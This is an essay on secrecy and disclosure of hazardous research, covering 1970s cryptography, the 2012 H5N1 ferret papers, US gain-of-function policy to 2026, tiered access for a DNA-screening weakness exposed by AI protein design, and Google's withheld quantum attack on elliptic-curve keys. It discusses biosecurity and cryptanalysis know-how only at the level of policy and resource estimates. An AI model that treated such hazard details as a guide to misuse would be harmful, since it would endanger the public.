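If the government tried to require a license to publish model weights, publishers could cite *Junger*, but the precedent fits weights less well than source code. The court protected code because programmers read it to learn each other's ideas. Nobody reads a model's billions of numerical weights that way, although researchers do study them and could argue that sharing them is part of scientific communication. The code and paper that explain how to train the model have a stronger claim to protection, even though they may be more useful to a rival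 laboratory.

### What open cryptography cost and what it protected

Officials in the 1970s feared that published research might give foreign governments codes that the NSA could not break, or show them that their existing codes were weak. They also feared it might expose American codes, some of which ran on equipment dating from soon after the Second World War. Hellman argued that a computerised economy without good encryption would itself be a danger to the country.

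Inman later largely accepted Hellman's view. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreigners had adopted the new methods much more slowly than he expected, so the damage to intelligence was less than he had feared. He said that in hindsight he would have asked how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect companies as well as the government. He cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter jet as an example of the harm weak civilian security can cause. His admission is more credible because it contradicted his former agency's argument, but it is one man's recollection, and outsiders cannot check it against classified records.

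The government was also partly responsible for the slow adoption. Once officials found they could not stop publication, they put more effort into influencing which codes people used. In the 1970s the NSA tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key in a proposed national encryption standard from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 56-bit key was 256 times easier to search for than a 64-bit key. Inman's experience therefore shows only that publication did limited harm while the government was holding back strong products, not that publication was harmless.

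Secret expertise sometimes helped the public too. The National Research Council noted that other changes the NSA suggested appear to have strengthened the standard against a form of attack that few people outside the agency knew about. But users had to trust that the agency was acting in good faith, and the shortened key gave them a reason to doubt it.

On balance, the evidence favours Hellman. By 2014 RSA protected most encrypted internet traffic, and banks and shops would have had to do without such methods if they had been kept secret. Officials complained that the published methods would work for everyone, but the methods were mainly a defence, which makes cryptography an easier case for openness than most dangerous knowledge.

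Hellman told Corrigan-Gibbs that when he made the decision, in the heat of the dispute, he had stopped asking what was right and thought about how much influence he would have. He came to distrust that reasoning after watching a documentary in which scientists explained why they had kept working on the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat. He said he would still have done most of what he did, but "it could have been something as bad as inventing nuclear weapons".

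## Pathogen research and access for vetted readers

A published method for making a virus more contagious protects nobody until someone uses it to develop a vaccine or spot outbreaks sooner, whereas published encryption protects anyone who installs it. Biologists have therefore looked for a compromise called tiered access, which gives the public a general account and reserves sensitive details for vetted people. US officials wanted to arrange this for two bird flu papers in 2012 but failed. Microsoft and a non-profit organisation managed it in 2025 for a paper on a weakness in the screening of DNA orders.

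### Two papers on bird flu

By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Health officials wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread that way. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded research on this by Ron Fouchier, at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo. Each produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a model for people. Fouchier announced his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted them to *Science*. Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

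US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. The government had set up this panel of outside experts after the anthrax letters of 2001, and the panel could advise journals but not stop them from publishing. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, first published in *Nature*, describes five and a half weeks of conference calls and hundreds of emails. On 21 November the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The board voted unanimously, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It had never asked for such a restriction before, even for two 2005 papers on reviving the 1918 flu virus.

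Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, disliked redaction and feared that one case would lead to more, but he decided that other people could repeat the work too easily. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher, stressed that nobody could take the details back after publication.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause in work on making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They extended the pause and ended it after a year (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The pause gave governments time to write rules for future experiments, but it did not affect the two papers because their experiments were already finished.

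### The search for a way to share the details

The US health department accepted the board's advice in December 2011, but it had no system for deciding who should get the details or for sending them. In March 2012 the NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the board that export controls and freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set one up quickly. Under President Reagan's 1985 directive, agencies restrict fundamental research by classifying it, but that would probably have kept the details from many of the foreign health officials who needed them.

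Redaction also threatened a framework for sharing flu viruses and information about them, which the World Health Organization's members had agreed on in 2011 after years of argument. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 was ruining poultry farmers, saw redacting the papers as withholding them.

In February the World Health Organization held a closed meeting in Geneva. The attendees, mostly flu researchers, recommended publishing both papers in full. Fouchier and Kawaoka explained there that their viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which some readers had not understood. The NIH then asked the board to look at revised versions.

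By the time the board met on 29 and 30 March, it had only two options in practice: recommend publishing each paper in full or not at all. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper, which involved a less dangerous hybrid virus, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. Akst reported in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t* that the US government agreed on 20 April to let both be published.

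According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought that nobody could use the revised papers to cause harm in the near future, since the viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought that knowing the mutations might help officials recognise dangerous strains in the wild. The six dissenters thought that an attacker could use Fouchier's paper immediately. They doubted that health officials could benefit as fast, because natural viruses might evolve differently and existing surveillance could not catch a highly contagious strain before it spread. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the two sides disagreed about whether the paper would help attackers more than defenders.

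The reversal is weak evidence that full publication was the best policy. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, and several colleagues said they would still have preferred controlled access. Osterholm complained afterwards that the presentations had been one-sided, and another dissenter, David Relman, said he had not had enough time to assess new data. Some observers questioned the board's independence because the NIH managed it, had paid for the flu research and funded some of the members. One member, Michael Imperiale, admitted he had thought about the risk of offending a funder, but said he had followed his conscience.

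Even the majority expected that researchers would soon produce findings too dangerous to publish openly but too useful to withhold. The whole board urged the government to create a practical, secure way to share such findings with people who had a legitimate need for them.

### A licence to publish

The Dutch government claimed the power to stop Fouchier's paper, while American officials had only given advice. It argued that the research fell under rules on exporting weapons technology, so he needed a licence to send the manuscript to a foreign journal. According to a presentation posted by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, the American debate had surprised the Dutch government, which saw a licence as the only tool available.

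Fouchier replied that his work was basic science, which the law exempted, and that the demand was censorship. He considered submitting the paper without a licence. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported that doing so could lead to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. He then applied for the licence under protest. GBH's *Bird flu scientist has applied for permit to export research* (2012) reported the application on 24 April, and the government granted the licence that month. *Science* published the paper in June.

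Erasmus went to court to overturn the principle that scientists might need an export licence to publish. A district court sided with the government in September 2013, which meant that similar H5N1 studies in the Netherlands would need licences too. An appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), the appeal court held that the lower court should never have taken the case, because Fouchier had already applied for and received a licence. Like Bernstein's lawsuit over encryption, the case ended without settling what the government could require in future.

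The licence also did little for security. The government could delay or block the paper, but once it granted the licence, it could not control who read it.

### US policy from 2012 to 2026

Relman said nobody on the board wanted to settle such questions "at the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute." US policy has since focused on whether to fund an experiment, before there are results to publish or withhold.

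The first new policy came out on 29 March 2012, while the board was still meeting. It required agencies to review closely any proposal involving one of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and one of seven kinds of effect, such as making an agent spread more easily. In February 2013 the health department added stricter conditions for experiments that would make H5N1 transmissible between mammals. One condition was that the virus must be one that could also evolve naturally. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important condition. If a virus is very unlikely to evolve naturally, making it in a laboratory creates a danger and teaches researchers little that could help in a real outbreak.

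Another condition in 2013 was that researchers would share their results broadly, which discouraged the department from funding work it might later want to redact. In its 2017 guidance for all agencies, the White House asked only that researchers communicate results "responsibly", because sharing them widely could sometimes help people misuse them.

In 2014 US federal laboratories reported several accidents and the discovery of forgotten vials of smallpox virus. That October the government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The health department lifted its part of the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a new review process.

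Only four projects went through that review in the next seven years. The department approved two with changes, funded the less risky part of a third, and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey by other researchers, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution, but Epstein still concludes that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the research was not being reviewed. Both can happen when a review depends on researchers and agencies to recognise their own risky projects.

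In May 2024 the Biden administration combined the existing rules into one policy, which dropped the "No Blue Sky" condition and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without a new policy.

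The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers work that could seriously harm society and that aims at, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. If a project might fall into this category but does not clearly do so, an independent body must review it first. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

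The policy contains little about publication. Before an agency funds a project that needed review, the researchers must have a plan for reducing its risks. The plan can include limiting what information they share and warning journals before submitting a paper. Journals "should consider" their own procedures for sensitive manuscripts, but the policy doesn't require any. It also doesn't create the secure system for sharing findings that the board wanted in 2012. However, its definition of serious harm to society can include an information hazard, so knowledge alone can count as dangerous.

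Research done entirely on computers is exempt from the ban, even if it designs new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list of concern. The ban applies once a funding proposal includes plans to make what was designed. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will instead convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology. The exemption protects much useful work, but it leaves computer files, which are easier to copy than a virus, outside the strictest rule.

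As of late 2026, agencies and institutions are still putting the new system in place. The policy gave agencies until mid-October to set up the independent review body and until mid-November to issue guidance to institutions, which have until mid-January 2027 to form their own review committees. Until agencies have issued their guidance and the reviews are running, the May 2025 order continues to suspend federal funding for any project that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research.

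In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH welcomed the first explicit federal ban on such research. In *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious disease experts told Infection Control Today that the ban could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. A funding ban avoids having to decide who may read the results, but defenders lose whatever they would have learned from them. It also doesn't stop privately funded work, which the government says it would need further legislation to prohibit.

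### The Paraphrase Project

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders, so that nobody can simply buy the genes for a dangerous toxin or virus. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and a colleague were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They found that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that the screening software did not reliably recognise. They worked only on computers, so they could not establish whether the altered proteins would still be harmful.

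In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz describes how the team then borrowed coordinated disclosure from computer security. They told a small group at the workshop, then spent ten months working in confidence with DNA suppliers, biosecurity organisations and others to test and improve the screening tools. Four commercial DNA companies took part. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Science* that October, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, after suppliers had widely adopted the patches. They found that the updated software was much better at detecting the altered proteins most likely to still work.

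The process took about two years, while Project Zero was then giving software vendors 90 days. Microsoft had less need for a deadline because the suppliers were helping to write the patches. But the patches help only when customers buy from a company that uses them. The federal framework on where government-funded researchers may buy synthetic DNA was in doubt, because the May 2025 order had also told officials to revise or replace it.

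The team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts about how much to publish. Some wanted everything public so that other scientists could reproduce and extend the work, while others feared giving attackers a guide. The team chose tiered access. Anyone can read the paper, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the sensitive data and code.

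IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how much harm it could do, from low-risk summaries to technical data and working software. Researchers who want access must give their name, institution and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether each applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. Successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material, including a promise not to pass it on, before they receive anything.

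Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing the material and reviewing requests indefinitely, so IBBIS does not have to charge applicants or find a new grant every few years. If the risk of some material falls, for example because better screening has made it useless to attackers, IBBIS can declassify it. Horvitz gives no timetable for this. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is supposed to take over.

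Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. It was an easier case than the bird flu papers. The suppliers who most needed the details had already used them to write the patches, whereas in 2012 health officials in many countries were still waiting for the details. In addition, a private organisation handled the requests, so the US government did not have to choose the readers or send the research abroad itself.

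The system's main weakness is that it relies on approved scientists to protect the files. A committee can turn away a stranger with no good reason to ask, but it can't retrieve a copy if an approved scientist breaks the agreement or is hacked. Horvitz gives no figures for requests, refusals or waiting times. The project has shown that a major journal will accept tiered access, but it is too early to judge how well the vetting works or how much legitimate research it delays.

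### Biosecurity Data Levels

IBBIS protects the details of one finished study. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, February 2026) proposed access controls for certain kinds of new pathogen data, whoever produces them. The main concern is AI models that learn from DNA and protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. A model trained on data that link a virus's genes to its behaviour might help someone design a more dangerous virus.

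*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out how such data could be controlled, an idea that more than 100 researchers had already endorsed in general terms. It sorts the data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, named after the safety levels of biological laboratories.

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Who could use the data |
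|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | People with a registered account |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics infect new species, survive outside a host or avoid detection | People whose identity has been verified |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | People with approval for a particular use |
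| 4 | What would make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its natural form | People who have passed screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and take away only results that somebody had checked. OpenSAFELY already does this with medical records in England. This protects the data better than a non-disclosure agreement because researchers never receive a copy. It could also stop them from taking away a model trained on the most hazardous data, since the model's outputs might reveal hazardous information. But such an environment is expensive, and training a large AI model needs far more computing power than most medical studies.

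Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Researchers would get a decision within a guaranteed time and could appeal. The rules would cover private laboratories as well as those with government funding, and the research's funders would not enforce them. These features address the complaints about the 2012 review and the gap in the July 2026 policy, though making the rules binding on private companies would require a law.

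Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the proposal, agreed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* that about 99% of biological data would probably stay at level 0. Pannu called this a guess, because nobody tracks such datasets, and thought that a few dozen laboratories at most produced data for the top levels. The estimate is reassuring for most biologists, but virologists would face almost all of the restrictions.

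### Whether leaving data out limits a model

Developers of two biological models have already tried leaving viruses out of the training data. EvolutionaryScale trained its protein model, ESM3, with and without viral proteins, and the version without them did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. Pannu, who worked on Evo 2, said that it performed close to randomly on the excluded viruses but still did well in other areas. The ESM3 result is better evidence that the missing data caused the difference, because its developers could compare the model with a version trained on viral proteins.

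Some of Bloomfield's co-authors then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people. It became better at predicting the sequences of human viruses it had not seen and which variants of the COVID-19 virus could escape immunity. This supports the idea that the data matter. It also shows that a developer who leaves data out of an open-weight model cannot stop someone else from adding them later. Controls on the data would make that harder, but the proposal covers only newly created data, and many viral sequences are already public.

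The tests also provide little evidence about the most tightly controlled levels. They mostly involved sequences, which generally belong at level 1, whereas levels 3 and 4 concern experiments that link sequences to effects such as faster spread. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that these experimental results are especially useful for dangerous models, but acknowledge that some models can already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will do. If future models can predict the effects without the experiments, controls on the results will achieve less. A low score on a virus test is also only indirect evidence that a model could not help design a dangerous virus.

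Pannu told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that developers currently have no expert guidance on which data pose a real risk, so some make their best guess. The proposal would at least replace those guesses with a shared rule that scientists could test and revise.

Academic incentives may be another obstacle. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, makes this point about a similar plan for biological AI tools. It says that universities took years to start rewarding researchers for releasing software openly, and that most committees would probably give less credit for a restricted release than an open one. Scientists who spend months arranging secure access to their data could have the same problem.

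### The COVID-19 objection

The same academic asked a harder question in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus entered human cells and how antibodies might block it. Vaccine developers used this work before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Many of those studies might have fallen under level 3 or 4.

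Bloomfield and colleagues had anticipated this problem and would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant and continuing outbreak. But in January 2020, a panel of experts would have had to decide on an exemption before anyone knew how far the virus would spread. A delay of even a few weeks could have slowed the development of vaccines, tests and forecasts.

Pannu's account of the vaccines suggests that the harm would have been smaller than this implies. Researchers designed the mRNA vaccines very quickly, but clinical trials, regulatory approval and distribution took much longer. A short delay in getting data would still have mattered if it had held up the start of the trials.

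Pannu also pointed out that the designers could work so fast because they knew from earlier research on the original SARS virus which protein to target. The proposal would restrict some research of that kind in the years before an outbreak, when no exemption applies. Vaccine researchers could have asked for access, but they might not have known in advance that they would need it. The best answer to the objection is probably to make the exemption automatic when a new virus starts infecting people, and let the panel restore the controls later if the threat turns out to be small. That would give up some security during an outbreak in exchange for speed.

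### Looking for sensitive research on bioRxiv

Access controls depend on someone recognising sensitive work before it is public. Like computer scientists, many biologists post their papers online before journal review, often on the preprint server bioRxiv. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could find sensitive preprints.

The team collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025. A keyword search for dangerous agents, techniques and policy terms picked out 2,361 of them, or 4.5%. The team took the 1,000 most recent and had the language model GPT-4.1 score each one three times, from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Twelve of the criteria came from US policy on risky pathogen research, and the team devised the other five to find excessive technical detail. They flagged any paper that averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion.

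The method flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers. Of these, 142 met a criterion for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, 114 met one for other dual-use research, and 53 met one of the team's own criteria. Some papers were in more than one group. If the 1,361 papers the team did not score were similar, the method would flag about 550 preprints in all, or 1% of the original collection.

A flagged paper is not necessarily dangerous. One flagged study investigated how a bat coronavirus might spread to people, which is the kind of work that public health officials need. The team did not read full papers, where most of the usable detail would be, or check whether anyone could turn the information into a weapon.

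The team also did not measure how often the flags were wrong. That would require experts to judge a large sample of the papers independently, which has not happened yet. As a partial check, the team scored 500 preprints that the keyword search had rejected and 500 from a server used mainly for other sciences. Their average scores were 0.020 and 0.001, compared with 1.162 for the main group. GPT-4.1 can therefore tell research on dangerous pathogens from unrelated work, but this check does not show whether it can do the harder task of telling risky pathogen research from routine pathogen research. A sample of 500 could also easily miss a few worrying papers among the roughly 50,000 that the search rejected.

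The scores were not very stable either. The team measured agreement between the three rounds on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 to rely on such scores and about 0.67 to draw tentative conclusions. GPT-4.1's agreement ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across the 17 criteria, with eight reaching the lower standard and none the higher one. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the same papers an average score of 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's average. The paper also uses different names for some criteria in its definitions and its results, so it is unclear exactly what a few of the scores measure.

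With so much disagreement, the software might help a human reviewer decide what to read first, but it should not block a paper by itself. Sharma and colleagues also released their annotated data so that others could check the work, which is good scientific practice, but a list of papers scored for apparent danger comes close to what Bostrom called an attention hazard.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that preprint servers ask authors to declare sensitive work, and that journals keep abstracts open but show detailed methods only to researchers whose identity has been verified. This would extend the approach that *Science* accepted for Microsoft's paper to many more studies. However, everything the software flagged would stay public, because the software read only titles and abstracts.

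## Google's withheld quantum attack circuits

In March 2026, researchers at Google and three other institutions announced how few resources a future quantum computer would need to break a widely used kind of encryption. They kept the method secret rather than sharing it with vetted readers, and published a cryptographic proof that they had it.

### What the team found

Elliptic curve cryptography can do the same job as Diffie and Hellman's key exchange with much smaller numbers. A user's private key is a number, k. The public key is a point on a curve, found by adding a fixed starting point to itself k times. A computer can do this quickly using shortcuts, but there is no known practical way for an ordinary computer to work back from the point to k. Bitcoin and Ethereum use such keys to authorise payments, and related systems protect web traffic, encrypted messages and electronic passports.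 A thief who recovers someone's private key can spend their cryptocurrency, and the owner usually cannot get it back.

In 1994 Peter Shor devised an algorithm that would let a quantum computer recover k. Since then, researchers have been estimating how large the computer would have to be. They count qubits, the units of quantum information, and Toffoli gates, the slow operations that largely determine the running time. Physical qubits are error-prone, so it takes hundreds of them to form one reliable "logical" qubit.

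In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) reported two circuits, or sequences of operations, for the attack. One needs fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other fewer than 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. They estimated that either would run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, a nearly 20-fold reduction from the best earlier estimate of about 9 million, which was for a different type of hardware.

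The attack would also be fast. Half of the calculation is the same for every victim, so an attacker could do it in advance and then recover a private key about nine minutes after seeing the public key. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, which might give the attacker time to intercept it.

No existing computer comes close to being able to run the attack circuits. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) puts the best machines at about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and at most about 100 logical ones.

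### The decision to withhold the circuits

Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the improvement in 2025, had published similar results before and meant to publish this one. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls that this time there was "pushback on the wisdom of publishing". He thought it possible, though not likely, that a computer able to run the attack would exist within years. Some companies, especially hardware makers, might not have replaced their encryption by then. The team compromised by publishing the computing resources the attack would need and withholding the circuits.

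Babbush and colleagues argued that defenders needed to know the computing resources an attack would require, but not the circuits, which could help an attacker. People who overestimate those resources, they reasoned, may put off switching to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. They compared withholding the circuits to coordinated disclosure, in which researchers often wait longer to publish flaws that are hard to fix.

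Cryptocurrencies are hard to fix because no single vendor can issue a patch. Users have to agree on new rules and then move their own coins. Up to 2.3 million bitcoins are both vulnerable and dormant, in many cases because the owners have lost their keys. Those owners can't move their coins to safety even if they are warned.

Publishing the figures without evidence also risked harm, because a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence, and even a false claim that someone can break it could do damage. Google therefore wanted to support its estimates without revealing the circuits. Babbush and Neven wrote that the company had also consulted the US government, and urged other research teams to follow its example.

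In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson wrote that Google's choice reminded him of the physicists Frisch and Peierls, who calculated how much uranium-235 a chain reaction needed. The comparison fits the secrecy but not the announcement, because Frisch and Peierls did not publicly prove that they had an answer.

### How the proof worked

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains the idea with a program that adds two secret numbers. A proof can convince anyone that the program ran correctly and produced 5, without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In Google's case the secret was a circuit and the program was a test of it:

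1. The program reads the secret circuit and publishes a digital fingerprint of it. Google cannot substitute another circuit later without changing the fingerprint.
2. The program uses the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 test questions. Changing the circuit changes the questions, which makes it hard to design a circuit that passes only because the questions are easy.
3. The program simulates the circuit on every question, checks the answers, and counts the qubits and gates. An ordinary computer can do this because this part of the attack uses only operations that are easy to simulate.
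4. If the circuit passes, other software turns a record of the whole run into a short proof. Anyone can check the proof, but it does not contain the circuit.

A circuit could pass the test and still give wrong answers for a few inputs. If it gave wrong answers for more than 1% of possible inputs, its chance of passing 9,024 random ones would be at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about one in 10³⁹. An attacker could tolerate a 1% error rate, because it would make Shor's algorithm fail at most 1% of the time.

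The proof covers only adding two points on the curve, the step that takes most of the computation. The full attack repeats this step 28 times. The lower-qubit circuit uses at most 2.7 million Toffoli gates per addition, and looking up the numbers to add takes about 0.2 million more. The total is 28 × 2.9 million, or about 81 million, within the published limit of 90 million.

### What outsiders could not check

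Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* pointed out that the proof would not catch a mistake in the rest of the attack, though a serious mistake was unlikely because the rest uses well-established methods. The proof also did not cover the estimate of 500,000 physical qubits, which assumes that engineers can keep error rates as low in a huge machine as they have in small ones.

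Outsiders also could not study the circuit to improve it or learn from it. They could only confirm the claim Google had chosen to prove. Symbolic Software considered Google very credible but worried about the precedent, because less trustworthy organisations could also ask people to accept a proof without the details.

Even so, the consultancy advised all its clients to design new systems with post-quantum cryptography, largely because switching late would do far more harm than switching early. At least one group of defenders therefore acted on the estimate of the computing resources the attack would need without seeing the circuits, as Google had hoped.

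### The false proof

About two weeks after Google's announcement, Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits produced a proof of a better circuit, with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Google's software accepted the proof, even though such a circuit is impossible.

Ryan had found bugs in the program that tested the circuits. It did not check that every operation was valid, so Ryan could disguise Toffoli gates as invalid operations, which the program carried out but did not count. The program also let a circuit erase information in a way that a quantum computer cannot. The circuit behind the false proof actually used about 6 million Toffoli gates.

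Google fixed the bugs, and Trail of Bits said that Google's scientific claims were unaffected. But before the fix, nobody could have told from the proof alone whether Google had a real circuit or had exploited the same bugs. People had to rely on the researchers' reputations, which the proof was supposed to make unnecessary. Trail of Bits said that such proofs still require trust, but in software instead of scientific experts. Ryan could find the bugs only because Google had published the testing program with clear instructions, which ultimately made its claim about the secret circuit more credible.

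### The reconstruction

On 1 June 2026, about two months after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published circuits that need similar resources, with full code. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) reports about 1.5% more qubits than Google and between 6.5% and 10% fewer Toffoli gates. He followed the field's usual practice of making results reproducible and did not discuss Google's reasons for secrecy.

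The main idea came from a paper Google's team had published a few months before the announcement. The paper concerned a different quantum algorithm, but much of the work in both algorithms is multiplication, and the paper explained how to multiply using fewer qubits. Gidney wrote that the team had known anyone could read its earlier papers, "put two and two together" and uncover the secret. The team had not expected the secret to last the year.

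This difficulty is common to withholding any method, because researchers build new methods from parts they also use elsewhere. Keeping one result secret may therefore require holding back others that look harmless. Google would have had to recognise the danger in the multiplication paper before publishing it, much as the NSA would have had to recognise RSA in a vaguely worded grant proposal.

### Open competition after June

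Other researchers soon improved on Google's result. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition to design the most efficient circuit for the same step. More than 100 people took part, using AI agents to propose and test changes. Each accepted entry was public, so later entrants could build on it. An entry's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its average number of Toffoli gates, with lower scores being better. By 26 July, the best score was less than half of Google's.

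The competition's problem was slightly easier than the real attack because one of the two points was known in advance. The organisers and entrants then adapted the best circuit to remove this advantage. The adapted version still used fewer qubits and gates than either of Google's circuits, although the teams counted them in slightly different ways.

| Circuit for one addition | Made public | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
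|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | Cost only, March 2026 | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewer gates | Cost only, March 2026 | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | In full, June 2026 | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | In full, June 2026 | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| ECDSA.Fail, adapted version | In full, September 2026 | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

Entrants also found a way around the testing method, which resembled Google's. They could change an irrelevant part of a circuit to draw a new set of 9,024 questions, and repeat this until the circuit passed. A circuit that fails on one question in 1,000 would pass about once in 8,300 attempts. This barely weakens Google's proof, because an error rate that low hardly affects the attack, and a circuit that was wrong more than 1% of the time would still have almost no chance of passing.

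Long and colleagues could not say how much the AI agents had sped up the work, because no comparable group worked without them. People supplied much of the research direction, while the agents were especially good at making many small refinements. In October, *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) reported that language models had also found a new design for modular inversion, a resource-intensive calculation in many versions of the attack. The same month, *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) described a circuit for one addition that used only 893 logical qubits and no more Toffoli gates than Google's published limit.

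AI is well suited to this kind of problem because a computer can check each attempt automatically, so such secrets will probably become harder to keep.

### Gidney's case for open publication

On the day Schrottenloher's paper appeared, Gidney congratulated him and concluded, "We should just publish openly." Gidney's main objection to withholding the circuits was that announcing a secret attracts attention to it. Quantum computing is a tiny field, so wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by 100. He said that the Google paper had directly prompted a public challenge on the same problem.

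The secrecy probably accounts for only part of that attention. A claim that a quantum computer could steal bitcoins in nine minutes would have been news even if Google had published the circuits. Publishing them would also have let others start improving them immediately, but it would have removed the puzzle that gave people one reason to spend time rediscovering what Google already knew.

Gidney also argued that knowing a solution exists can be enough to help someone find it. The mathematician George Dantzig solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework. Google had disclosed that a circuit requiring far fewer resources existed, and roughly how many it required. This objection applies to any announcement of the resource estimate, with or without a proof. Google could have avoided the problem only by saying nothing, which would have left defenders without warning.

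Finally, criminals and hostile governments can learn from a proof whom to threaten for the secret. Gidney thought publishing such a proof would be "idiotic" if capable quantum computers already existed. The danger is much smaller while nobody can run the attack, but it lasts as long as the secret does. Publishing the circuits openly would remove it, because there would be no secret left to extort.

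### What the delay was worth

The two-month delay helped much less here than it would have with ordinary software, which can often be patched in that time. Nobody had a computer that could run the circuits during those two months, and no major cryptocurrency could have replaced its encryption that quickly. To protect anyone, the circuits would have had to stay secret until a capable computer existed, and ideally until defenders had finished switching. Google's target for switching is 2029. In a draft, NIST, the US standards agency, proposes discouraging the vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallowing them after 2035. The dormant bitcoins would need protection indefinitely.

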